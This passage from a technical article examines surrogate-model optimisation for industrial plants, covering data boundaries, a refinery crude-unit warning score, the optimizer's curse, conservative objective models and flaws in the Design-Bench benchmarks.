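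As with the coal study's conformal intervals, the guarantee covers only new rows that resemble the ones set aside. Consecutive minutes on a plant are nearly identical, so it is safer to set aside whole weeks than random rows. The method also does not limit how much empty space the boundary includes. Even a low overall exclusion rate can remove an important operating mode. For example, if the high-load mode accounts for only 4% of the rows, a density threshold that excludes the 5% of rows in the sparsest regions can remove that mode completely.

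A tighter boundary makes predictions more reliable but gives up possible gains. Zhu and Burer measured both effects on a problem with five variables, a known objective and one learned constraint. The errors below are medians relative to box bounds.

| Boundary | Prediction error | Violation of the true constraint | Error in the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
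| Convex hull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Extended hull | 0.18 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 10% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Solutions found within the extended hull did not break the constraint in the median run, but they missed the true optimal value by twice as much as those found within box bounds. Enlarging the hull by 5% of the box's diameter recovered more than half of that loss while barely reducing accuracy. The same 5% was far too loose in a pricing problem with two decision variables, where the enlarged hull performed no better than the box. An engineer would have to tune the margin for each plant, ideally by solving the problem at several margins and checking how much of the predicted gain appears only at the loosest ones.

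Zhu and Burer give one example with real records, using avocado sales in eight regions of the United States. With only a price cap of $2, the solver predicted a weekly profit of $45.84 million. Box bounds reduced this to $39.51 million, the hull to $38.02 million, the isolation forest to $34.37 million and the extended hull to $32.54 million. The researchers consider the last figure the most reliable and note that it is 4.6% above the average revenue for an off-peak week, but this compares profit with revenue. Shipping 30 million avocados costs at least $3 million in their model, so revenue under the extended hull solution is at least 14% above the average. Nobody charged these prices, so it is unknown how much of the $13 million difference between the highest and lowest predictions was real profit.

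## A refinery crude unit where the model was weak inside the boundary

A boundary around the data keeps the solver near recorded operating conditions, but the surrogate can still be inaccurate there. A network may fit most rows of data closely and a few badly, and its average error does not show where the badly fitted rows are. In October 2026, *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* proposed a way to find them. The researchers tried it on a simulated crude distillation unit, which heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point into naphtha, kerosene, gas oil and a heavy residue called fuel oil.

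### The simulations and the first networks

The researchers ran a commercial process simulator for 817 blends of four crude oils, always with a total feed of 81 kg/s. The simulator's flows and temperatures match the real unit's records to within a few percent. Seven separate surrogate networks predict six product flows and the carbon dioxide emissions. Their inputs are the flow of each crude, the heat supplied to a reboiler, and the heat removed by each of two condensers.

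On test rows, five of the seven networks explained more than 99% of the variation, and the one for heavy naphtha explained 98%. The fuel-oil network's error was 10.3 g/s, on a flow of about 46 kg/s. The network for the gas stream, which was close to zero in most simulations, did worse than always predicting the average.

The team kept the gas stream in the objective even though its model was the worst. The objective adds up the six products, each divided by its own range, and subtracts the scaled heating and cooling loads. Gas has the smallest range, so a kilogram of predicted gas raises the objective more than a kilogram of any other product, and about ten times as much as a kilogram of fuel oil.

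### A second network that predicts the first one's error

The method adds a second network for each output:

1. Fit the first network and fix its parameters.
2. For every training row, subtract its prediction from the simulated value. The difference is the residual.
3. Fit a second network that predicts the residual from the same inputs.
4. At any new point, use the size of the predicted residual as a warning score.

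The score can be computed even where the true output is unknown. It works only if the first network's errors follow a pattern, because the second network cannot learn anything from random noise. Adding the predicted residual to the first prediction also gives a corrected value. This correction cut the fuel-oil error on test rows from 10.3 to 4.7 g/s, but raised the light-naphtha error from 10.9 to 18.7 g/s and more than tripled the carbon dioxide error. The team chose fuel oil for the detailed analysis because its correction had helped most on the validation rows, the 15% of simulations set aside for such choices.

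The researchers used the same rows, about 120 of them, to set the warning threshold. For each row they knew both the first network's actual error and the score. They tried every pair of cut-offs from the 80th to the 95th percentile, one for a "high" error and one for a "high" score. The pair that best balanced catching high errors against avoiding false alarms was the 94th percentile of the errors and the 93rd of the scores, which put the threshold at 11.92 g/s. They fixed it before looking at the test rows.

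On 123 test rows, the score caught 10 of the 11 high errors and raised two false alarms. That is a good result, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 59% to nearly 100%. The test rows were also random simulations, so the catch rate may be different on points chosen by a solver.

### What the solver returned

The team then optimised the blend and the heating and cooling loads under a Mahalanobis constraint, first with seven different upper limits on carbon dioxide and then with none. All eight solutions exceeded the threshold.

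| CO₂ ceiling (kg/h) | Predicted CO₂ (kg/h) | Score (g/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,198.8 | 8,198.8 | 13.1 |
| 8,240.2 | 8,235.2 | 26.1 |
| 8,281.5 | 8,276.5 | 35.1 |
| 8,322.8 | 8,317.8 | 49.7 |
| 8,364.2 | 8,359.2 | 65.7 |
| 8,405.5 | 8,400.5 | 84.3 |
| 8,446.8 | 8,441.8 | 101.5 |
| None | 8,198.8 | 13.1 |

The published figures suggest why. Subtracting each score from the corrected fuel-oil flow gives about 44.20 kg/s in every run, the lowest flow in the simulations. The solver evidently pushed the first network's prediction down to its lower limit each time, and a network has few training examples at the edge of its data.

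Without a ceiling on carbon dioxide, the solver returned the solution with the lowest emissions on record. That solution satisfies every ceiling, so the solver should have returned it every time, but in six runs the predicted emissions were 5 kg/h below the ceiling. The problem also includes a lower limit on carbon dioxide, which the team apparently raised along with the ceiling. If so, the high scores belong to settings where the lower limit forced emissions higher than the solver would otherwise have chosen. An engineer who only wanted to cap emissions would use the solution found without a ceiling, whose score is 10% above the threshold.

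In a second study, the team varied the supply of one crude, Arab Heavy, in nine steps from 51.73 to 0.12 kg/s. Six solutions scored from 6.0 to 11.0 g/s, below the threshold. The three with the least Arab Heavy exceeded it, scoring 12.3, 14.6 and 23.7 g/s. In the last two, the predicted fuel-oil flow was again at its recorded minimum.

### The size of a "weak" error

The largest score, 101.5 g/s, is about 0.2% of the fuel-oil flow and 3% of its range in the simulations. The threshold is 0.03% of the flow. Few refineries would care about errors this small, and the simulator probably differs from the real unit by more. A 2% simulator error in fuel-oil flow would be about 900 g/s, nine times the largest score.

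"Weak" therefore means only that the predicted error is large compared with this network's usual errors. A threshold at the 93rd percentile would flag 7% of the validation rows however accurate the network was. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are relative, and suggest replacing the error percentile with an accepted engineering limit where one exists. With a limit of 0.5% of the flow, all 17 solutions would probably have passed.

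### Loads that the simulator calculates from the blend

The choice of inputs may be a more serious problem. The program that ran the simulator set only the four blend fractions and read the other quantities back. The reboiler and condenser loads were therefore apparently outputs, like the gas turbine's exhaust temperature, but the solver could choose them independently of the blend. The four fractions must add up to one, so the simulator had three degrees of freedom, while the solver had up to seven.

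The solution without a ceiling looks like a consequence of this. It combines the lowest fuel-oil flow on record with the lowest carbon dioxide. In the simulations, carbon dioxide rises almost exactly with reboiler heat, and reboiler heat has a correlation of −0.80 with fuel oil, so blends that yield little fuel oil normally need more heat and emit more carbon dioxide. If −0.80 is treated as an ordinary correlation, the solution's pair of predictions has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11 from the average simulation, compared with about 4 for the solution with the highest score. This rough calculation suggests that the solution with the lowest score in the sweep is also the least plausible. The constraint did not prevent this because it covers only the inputs, and the score covers only the error in fuel oil.

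The mass balance constraint is similarly doubtful. It requires the predicted products to add up to within 2 kg/s of the feed, but in the simulations they average 78.3 kg/s from 81.0 kg/s of crude, so the average simulation breaks the limit with a gap of 2.7 kg/s. The real unit also makes liquefied petroleum gas, which has no network. A solver can narrow the gap by lowering the feed to 80 kg/s, which the problem allows. But the simulations never varied the total feed, so the networks could not learn that the products would fall with it.

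Rerunning the simulator would settle these questions, but the researchers report no reruns at the returned points. They write that the solutions "require independent checks through simulator reruns or controlled plant trials". Checking all 16 distinct solutions would take about 2% as many runs as the team had already automated. Each rerun would show the blend's true fuel-oil flow and the reboiler heat it actually needs.

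### The same score on the gas turbine

The researchers also applied the method to the 395 MW gas turbine, where it worked less well. For heat rate, the score caught 12 of 22 high errors on test rows and raised 8 false alarms. They then maximised the predicted efficiency at five fuel flows, and the score flagged four of the five solutions.

The relation used earlier, efficiency = 3,600 / heat rate, can also be used here to check the two networks against each other. Before correction, they disagreed by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. Correcting the heat rates reduces the disagreement at all five fuel flows, to between 0.05 and 0.6 points, so the second network had learned something real. But the largest remaining disagreement is at the one solution that passed, where the predicted efficiency was 43.05%, the highest value on record, and the corrected heat rate implies 42.4%.

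### Why the chosen setting looks better than it is

A warning score flags places where the model fits badly, but choosing the setpoints with the best prediction creates an error even if the model is equally good everywhere.

Suppose n settings have the same true value v, and the surrogate predicts v + eᵢ for setting i, where the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Because the true values are equal, a solver that maximises the prediction picks the setting with the largest error, and the surrogate overestimates that setting's value by that amount.

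The largest error is below zs only if all n errors are, which has the probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density. The expected overstatement is therefore s × mₙ, with

mₙ = ∫ z n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

| Settings compared | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
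| 1,000 | 3.24s |

The overstatement here comes entirely from choosing among predictions, none of which is biased on its own. (Grossmann calculates the value for 1,000 numerically in an online note.) Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) includes parts of that paper.

The settings need not be equally good. Let c be the chosen setting and b the truly best one, and write v̂ for predictions. Then

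v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b.

The first step holds because no true value exceeds v_b, and the second holds because the solver chose the highest prediction. If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overstatement on the left averages at least zero.

The effect shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest, because its real advantage then usually decides the solver's choice. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected overstatement for three options as 0.85s when their true values are equal, 0.54s when they are s apart, and 0.07s when they are 3s apart. The original paper had given 0.22s for the middle case. In plant optimisation, the overstatement tends to be near the high end of this range, because costs usually change little around an optimum, so many settings are almost equally good.

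### Errors that candidates share

A surrogate's errors are seldom independent. Two settings that differ by 1% get nearly the same prediction, and usually nearly the same error. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the settings share and a part of its own. The shared part does not affect the choice, and the expected overstatement becomes

s × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ.

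With ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 settings, the overstatement is about 1.0s instead of 3.2s. The shared error remains, and although it averages zero over many models, an engineer has only one model, which may be too optimistic everywhere. Negative correlation increases the overstatement, from 0.56s to 0.80s for two settings with perfectly opposed errors.

The number of points a solver evaluates is therefore a poor guide to n. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a study of automatic tuning for language models, notes that successive proposals are correlated and may amount to fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. n can still be large when there are many decision variables. If the errors change noticeably over a third of each variable's range, a box with nine variables has about 20,000 (3⁹) roughly separate regions, and the overstatement is about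 4s.

The model's errors also vary in size across settings. Suppose ten settings near the data have errors with standard deviation s, and ten equally good settings far from it have errors with standard deviation 3s. The optimiser will usually pick a distant setting, and the model's expected overstatement of how good that pick is will be at least 4.6s. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft-wing design, reports the same pattern: error variance is largest away from the data, where optimisation tends to lead.

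The refinery scores don't fit the simple formula. With s = 10.3 g/s, even 4s is 41 g/s, less than half the largest score. The first network also underestimates fuel oil, which the objective counts as a benefit, whereas the formula predicts an overestimate. The high scores probably reflect a poor fit at the edge of the data more than chance errors favoured by selection. Nobody has measured how much the solver overstated the objective as a whole, including the unreliable gas term.

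### Why a second fitted model is not enough

Evaluating the surrogate again at its own optimum returns the same number with the same error. The usual remedy is to fit a second model to separate data and use it to evaluate the optimum. This removes errors that come from random noise in the first data set, but not errors that both models share.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. The true output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a setting t goes from 0 to t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An engineer fits a line through the origin to evenly spread data. If t₀ is 0.99, the fitted line explains 96% of the variation and has its maximum at t = 1, where it predicts an output of 0.995 but the true output is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would be practically identical, so it would seem to confirm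 the prediction, however much data there was.

They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using a simulation designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluating the assignments with fitted models still showed employment gains of about 60%. Of the 55 papers they reviewed from one management journal, 53 used a fitted model to evaluate their decisions, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decisions.

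The refinery's second network is a check of this kind. It uses the same simulations and the same seven inputs as the first, so it cannot learn what happens when the total feed changes. One of the chiller plants described in the next sections uses disagreement among an ensemble of models as a penalty. This has the same limit, because the models can all be wrong in the same way.

Accuracy on random test rows does not show whether an optimiser can rely on a model either. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model with a near-perfect R² can still select the worst possible candidate. In one experiment, they fitted two linear models the same way to predict a classifier's performance from its settings. Each model overestimated performance by more than a set tolerance on about 25% of random candidates. When they used each model to select the candidate with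 the best predicted performance from 1,000, one model never overestimated its selection by more than the tolerance, while the other always did.

The proposed remedy is to let the model choose as it would in use, then measure the true value of its choices. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of choices fail, about 300 must be tested without a failure. That is practical with a simulator, but hardly on a boiler. Sixteen reruns of the refinery simulator without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 17%, although even one failure could be informative.

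The surrogate's optimum may not be the optimum of the model or plant it replaces, which Misener and Biegler call the verification problem. A detailed simulator can check the surrogate more fully than an identity like the one between efficiency and heat rate, but the simulator also differs from the plant. Confirming a predicted saving therefore requires plant measurements, from a trial like the alternating one suggested for the coal plant.

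### The 34% cut in nitrogen oxides at a cement kiln

Fayaz and colleagues describe their 34% reduction as a surrogate projection and say that no operating plant has used the framework yet. Their checks on production and clinker quality also come from models trained on the plant's data, one for each.

The 34% average cut also leaves out some unfavourable trials. It covers only the 3,761 of 3,959 trials that started at normal emission levels. Another 19 started above 500 ppm, and their average cut was 64%. In 21 more, the result failed the production or quality check. In the remaining 158, which all started below 250 ppm, predicted emissions rose by an average of 18%. If the failed trials are counted as no change, the average cut over all 3,959 is about 32%, so the omission changes the headline figure only slightly.

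The 158 increases are also puzzling because a solver that could keep the existing settings should not return a worse prediction on the same model. Fayaz and colleagues explain that the kiln was already close to a local optimum. The penalties for unusual settings may also have outweighed the emissions. Or the starting values may be measurements and the final ones predictions, in which case part of the apparent reduction would occur even if no setting changed. This is because a reading above 500 ppm is often partly a temporary spike, and a model with seven current inputs would predict something closer to the average.

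Selecting the setting with the lowest prediction could add to this. The surrogate's mean absolute error is 7.4%, which implies a standard deviation of about 9% if the errors are normal. If 1,000 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, selection would produce an apparent cut of about 30%. The errors are surely not independent here, because each variable could move by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.9 between errors, the apparent cut would be about 9%. Selection alone therefore probably does not explain the whole 34% cut, but the published accuracy is not enough to determine how much of it is real.

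Fayaz and colleagues calculated the annual saving of 290 tonnes of nitrogen oxides by reducing the measured emissions in every minute of the two-year record by 34%, or by 64% above 500 ppm. They applied the 34% cut even to minutes below 250 ppm, where they had found little room for improvement. They also treated each minute separately, although their prediction error fell from 5.7% to 2.0% when they added the previous 20 minutes of operation to the inputs. The kiln's emissions evidently depend on its recent history, so a new setting would need time to show its effect. A trial would have to hold each group of settings for much longer than 20 minutes and compare measured emissions at the same feed rate.

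## Benchmark tests of models trained to be pessimistic

The data boundaries restrict the solver and the refinery's warning score flags its answer, but neither changes the surrogate. Another remedy is to train the surrogate to give pessimistic predictions at the points a solver would otherwise pick. Machine-learning researchers developed this idea for designing materials, DNA sequences and robots, and have tested it mainly on benchmarks. They call the problem offline model-based optimisation, which means searching for the best input using only a fixed set of past results.

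### Lowering predictions where a solver would go

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, introduced the method that later work usually takes as its reference. The surrogate is a neural network f̂ that predicts a score, and higher scores are better. (For a cost, the signs reverse.) Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded inputs.
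2. From each one, make 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, moving the input each time in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. The endpoints are inputs that a solver would be likely to return, and the network probably overrates them.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss

loss = ½ × mean of (f̂(x) − y)² over the records + α × (mean of f̂ at the endpoints − mean of f̂ at the records).

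The first term is the usual squared error. The second lowers the predictions at the endpoints and subtracts the predictions at the records, which keeps those from falling too. Without the subtraction, the network could reduce its loss by lowering every prediction, including those for inputs with known results.

The optimiser then starts from the best record and takes the same 50 steps on the finished network. The number of steps has to match, because training lowers predictions only in the region that 50 steps can reach.

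The weight α sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the network's predictions at the endpoints are still too high, and if it is too large, the optimiser never moves beyond the data. A good value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and adjust α automatically during training to keep the mean prediction at the endpoints at most τ above the mean prediction at the records. They use τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous inputs and τ = 2 for all tasks with discrete inputs.

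### Three records and one setting

A small example shows how the penalty moves the optimum. Suppose a plant has one setting x, and its true efficiency in per cent is

f(x) = 41.1 + 0.6x − 0.25x².

The best setting is x = 1.2, with an efficiency of 41.46%. The records contain three measurements, 40.3, 41.0 and 41.5, taken at x = −1, 0 and 1. Each is within 0.1 of the truth. The quadratic through them is

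f̂(x) = 41 + 0.6x − 0.1x²,

which has its maximum at x = 3. The model predicts 41.9% there, but the true efficiency is 40.65%, worse than at two of the three recorded settings.

Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 moves from x = 1 to 1.2, and after 50 steps it reaches 2.99. The other two records lead to almost the same point. The penalty therefore lowers the prediction near x = 3, which makes the curve bend more sharply and moves its peak to the left. The next round of ascent ends at the new peak, and training settles where the penalty and the squared error balance. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

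0.2x + α(9x³ − 4.5x) = 0.6

for the position of the peak.

| Weight α | Chosen setting | Predicted efficiency | True efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 41.90% | 40.65% |
| 0.01 | 1.58 | 41.51% | 41.42% |
| 0.02 | 1.36 | 41.45% | 41.45% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 41.31% | 41.45% |

A weight of 0.01 removes most of the error, although the model is still slightly optimistic. At 0.1 the optimum is back inside the recorded range and the prediction is too low. The model also fits the records less well, predicting 41.3% at x = 1, where the measured value was 41.5%.

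The penalty would have the same effect if the first quadratic were correct. With α = 0.02, the plant would then run at x = 1.36 with an efficiency of 41.63%, below the 41.9% available at x = 3. Training cannot distinguish the two cases because the three records are the same in both.

### What the lower bound assumes

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than the true average there. They assume that the network is extremely wide, so that its predictions respond almost linearly to small changes in its weights. They also assume that there is a limit to how steeply the true function can change, and that the network can be much steeper.

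The bound applies to an average over many endpoints, but an optimiser returns only one, and the network can still overestimate the value of that point if it underestimates others. For the returned point, the paper adds an offset that depends on the network's steepness and on the distance to the other endpoints. The claim in its introduction that the models "never overestimate" values close to the data is stronger than the theorem.

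The version used in the experiments doesn't have the guarantee either, because it fixes τ instead of making α large enough. With τ = 0.5, the constraint allows the network to predict that the endpoints are half a standard deviation better than the average record. If they are no better than average, the prediction can be too high by that amount. The paper also reports that larger values of τ made the optimisation more stable, which is odd because the constraint as printed allows more optimism when τ is larger.

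The method has two further limits for a plant engineer. Solvers such as SNOPT and COBYLA are not confined to 50 steps from a data record, so they can reach points that the model overrates and that training never penalised. The published method also covers only the objective. A surrogate for emissions would need its own penalty, with the opposite sign, so that it errs towards predicting too much.

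Ma and Zhao show how to test whether a model is pessimistic. Suppose the model overpredicts by more than some tolerance on at most a share p of random candidates. If a solver picks the one with the highest predicted value from N such candidates, the chance that the model overpredicts that pick by more than the tolerance is at most Np. For 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk, p must be 0.005% or less. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 random tests without a failure. Testing the candidates the solver picks, as described for the refinery, requires far fewer tests.

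### Eight design tasks

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight tasks for comparing such methods. In each, an algorithm gets a fixed data set but no access to the function that scores new designs. In Ant and D'Kitty, it chooses the numbers, 60 and 56 respectively, that describe the limbs of a simulated four-legged robot. In Hopper, it chooses the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot. In Superconductor, it chooses a chemical formula, given as amounts of 86 elements, to get a high critical temperature. The other four tasks are discrete. The algorithm chooses a DNA sequence to bind to a protein in two of them, a molecule in ChEMBL, and the structure of an image-recognition network in NAS.

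In most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best designs so that the algorithm has room to improve on the data it receives. For Ant and D'Kitty, the algorithm receives only the worst 40% of about 25,000 recorded shapes. A score of 1 equals the best design in the full data set, including the withheld designs. Each method proposes 128 designs, and only the best one counts towards its score. The table gives averages over eight runs. Each ensemble consists of five ordinary networks, and the ascent uses either their mean or their lowest prediction.

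| Task | Best visible record | Plain ascent | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
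| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |

Ant is the clearest success. Plain ascent started from good recorded shapes and made them much worse, which is the same failure as in the power plants. The conservative model's penalty prevented this and led to a design nearly as good as the best hidden one.

The conservative model helped little or not at all on other tasks. On Superconductor it did worse than plain ascent, presumably because it kept the search from reaching designs that score highly on the benchmark. On the shorter DNA sequences, plain ascent already scored 0.977, so there was no overrating to correct. On NAS the conservative model barely improved on the best record, although a Bayesian optimisation method scored 1.079.

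Scoring the best of 128 designs is generous, because the benchmark uses the true function to pick it. An operator who tried 128 setpoints for an hour each would need more than five days. The median design better indicates what a single attempt would give. In the 2021 paper, the conservative model's median was 0.519 on Ant and 0.375 on Hopper, both below the best visible record, and 0.885 on D'Kitty, about equal to it. Plain ascent did much worse, with medians of 0.134, 0.092 and 0.509. On these tasks, conservative training mostly protected the search against bad designs, and a typical proposal did not improve on the best design already known.

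### Subtracting the spread of an ensemble

Pessimism does not require a special loss. An engineer can fit several surrogates, calculate the mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) of their predictions, and maximise

m(x) − k s(x),

where k sets the degree of pessimism. One of the chiller plants in the next section runs with a penalty of this kind. Taking the minimum of five models, as in the table, is similar. If the predictions scatter normally, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

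This works well in the example with three records. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, many quadratics fitted to data with different errors give predictions at x = 3 with a standard deviation of about 1.04 points, because the curvature is so uncertain. With k = 1, the optimum moves from 3 to about 1.4, where the true efficiency is 41.45%.

The result changes if the ensemble consists of straight lines. The best line through the records predicts 42.7% at x = 3, which is 2.1 points too high, but the lines' standard deviation there is only 0.22 points. The predictions agree because every line has efficiency rising at a constant rate. With a hundred times as many measurements at the same three settings, the standard deviation would fall to 0.022 points, but the error would stay at about 2.1 points. The spread measures how much the predictions depend on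 noise in the data, and it does not include error from an assumption that every member shares.

A neural network's assumptions are less obvious than a straight line's, but members of an ensemble usually have the same structure and inputs and are trained in the same way on the same records. If two pumps have always run together, every member may estimate the same split of flow between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) also warn in their review of the field, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, that uncertainty estimates from ensembles can be unreliable.

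The benchmark scores are consistent with this. Using the minimum of the five networks' predictions instead of the mean raised the Ant score only from 0.445 to 0.479, while the conservative model scored 0.944. The five networks evidently overrated many of the same bad shapes.

### Lower confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model that gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each prediction. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related and usually decreases with the distance between them. The variance is

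σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + sI)⁻¹ kₓ,

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of records, kₓ those between x and each record, and s is the noise variance. Far from every record, kₓ is close to zero, so the variance returns to its starting value k(x, x). The lower confidence bound μ(x) − κσ(x) is then pessimistic far from the data by construction, which an ensemble cannot guarantee.

However, what counts as far depends on the kernel. It has a length scale for each input or direction, normally estimated from the records. If two pumps always ran in step, the records don't show how quickly the output changes when one runs alone. If the length scale chosen for that direction is too long, σ stays small at untested combinations and the model is overconfident there.

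Computation is another obstacle, because the time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of records. A year of minute-by-minute records would need a matrix K of more than 250 billion entries, which would take up over 2 terabytes in double precision. Engineers would have to use fewer records or an approximation.

Design-Bench does not test lower confidence bounds. Its Gaussian-process entry, the Bayesian optimisation method that did well on NAS, uses expected improvement, a rule that favours uncertain points because the points it selects are normally measured next. The method's scores of 0.402 on Superconductor and 0.550 on Hopper are therefore little guide to how a lower confidence bound would perform.

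### Methods that now score higher

Conservative models no longer rank highest in benchmark tests. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, compared 22 methods on five of the Design-Bench tasks. The conservative model came seventh, with an average rank of 9.5, compared with 11.6 for plain ascent and 11.2 and 11.5 for the two ensembles. The paper's own two methods came first and second, with average ranks of 2.2 and 2.7. They train a network to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores.

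Ranking methods are based on the idea that a solver only has to tell which of two designs is better. Tan and colleagues trained several surrogates and measured their errors on good designs left out of the training data. Those errors barely predicted the quality of the final design, with rank correlations of about 0.2 on D'Kitty and −0.2 on the shorter DNA task. For a measure of how correctly the surrogates ordered designs, the correlation was at least 0.5 on both tasks, but close to zero on Superconductor and the longer DNA task.

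Ranking is less useful on a plant, because a network that only ranks settings cannot predict whether emissions will stay below a permit limit or estimate the saving to compare with the cost of a trial.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer method that had the best average rank, 3.1 among 25 methods. It arranges the records into sequences of increasingly better designs, trains a generative model on these sequences and uses the model to propose further designs. Conservative models remain a standard comparison, as in *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026).

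Average ranks make the differences between methods look larger than they are. In Tan and colleagues' results, the best ranking method averages 0.82 over the five tasks, the conservative model 0.78 and plain ascent 0.65. The conservative model's score also varies between papers. On Ant it was 0.944 in 2022, 0.916 in Tan and colleagues' comparison and 0.863 in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026). Differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as which of the better methods is used.

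Qian and colleagues review a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn these functions accurately on average from a reasonable number of samples, and their minimum is easy to find when the function is known. Yet no algorithm can reliably get much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from the samples alone. The functions are artificial worst cases, but they rule out any general guarantee based on average accuracy. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of problem, accuracy along the optimiser's path is enough. Plant records rarely contain the data needed for that accuracy when the path leaves ordinary operation.

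### Flaws in the early benchmarks

The largest gain reported for conservative models was on Hopper, a faulty task. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) leaves Hopper out because the scores in its data set differ from those the simulator gives for the same controllers, apparently due to a bug.

This matters for the main 2021 result, in which the conservative model averaged 0.985 over seven tasks and the next best method, the ensemble mean, averaged 0.852. The conservative model scored 2.056 on Hopper. Without that task, its average falls to 0.81, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for two older methods based on generative models, and its lead shrinks from 16% to about 1%. Its advantage over plain ascent on Ant and D'Kitty does not depend on Hopper, and Tan and colleagues also found it.

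Nobody synthesises the materials proposed in the Superconductor task, so a random forest fitted to the full data set scores them. The benchmark thus evaluates one fitted model with another, which was also the weakness of the evaluations that Bastani and colleagues criticised. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between this forest and held-out measurements, but *ExPT* (2023) found only a weak correlation with the recorded values and dropped the task. If the forest overrates unusual formulas, a cautious method loses points for avoiding them, so the conservative model's poor result on this task is weak evidence against it.

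*ExPT* also left out ChEMBL, on the grounds that all methods scored nearly the same, although the original results ranged from 0 to 0.65. Tan and colleagues left out ChEMBL, NAS and Hopper, so they used five of the eight tasks.

A newer suite, SOO-Bench, adds problems with exact formulas. These include small industrial problems, such as operating an alkylation process, and spacecraft trajectories with up to 22 variables, described in *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025). Kim and colleagues explain that the suite also scores stability, meaning whether the designs visited during the search keep beating the best recorded design. This is useful because someone with only old data cannot tell when to stop searching. In the 2021 tests, plain ascent often reached a good design and then ruined it with further steps, while the conservative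 model's results stayed nearly level.

### Inputs that a designer can choose freely

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues write that their tasks are "not intended to be *real*". The tasks differ from plants most in their inputs. A robot designer can choose each limb length separately, and a laboratory can order any short DNA sequence. No control system links the inputs, the weather does not change the score, and each robot simulation starts anew and lasts at most 1,000 time steps.

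Training a model to be pessimistic adds no information about which variables a control system can move. A conservative surrogate for the cement kiln would still treat the inlet pressure and the fan speed as separate inputs, although the kiln's controller adjusts the fan speed to hold the pressure. The penalty might discourage combinations far from the records, as a data boundary would, but it applies to possible and impossible moves alike. Like the coal study's cap, it can therefore still allow moves that are just beyond what the plant can do. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, report a similar problem in materials design, where candidates chosen without regard to physics, manufacturing and cost rarely pass engineering review. Their article describes their own company's product, which builds in such constraints.

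The superconductor task originally had this problem too. The published data described each material by properties such as the mean atomic mass of its elements, and a solver could choose values that nobody could turn back into a material. According to the 2021 paper, the benchmark replaced these properties with the amount of each element, which a chemist can at least write as a formula. The equivalent for a plant is to let the solver choose only the setpoints that operators enter, and to have the surrogate predict everything that follows from them.

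## Two chiller plants run live by a learned model

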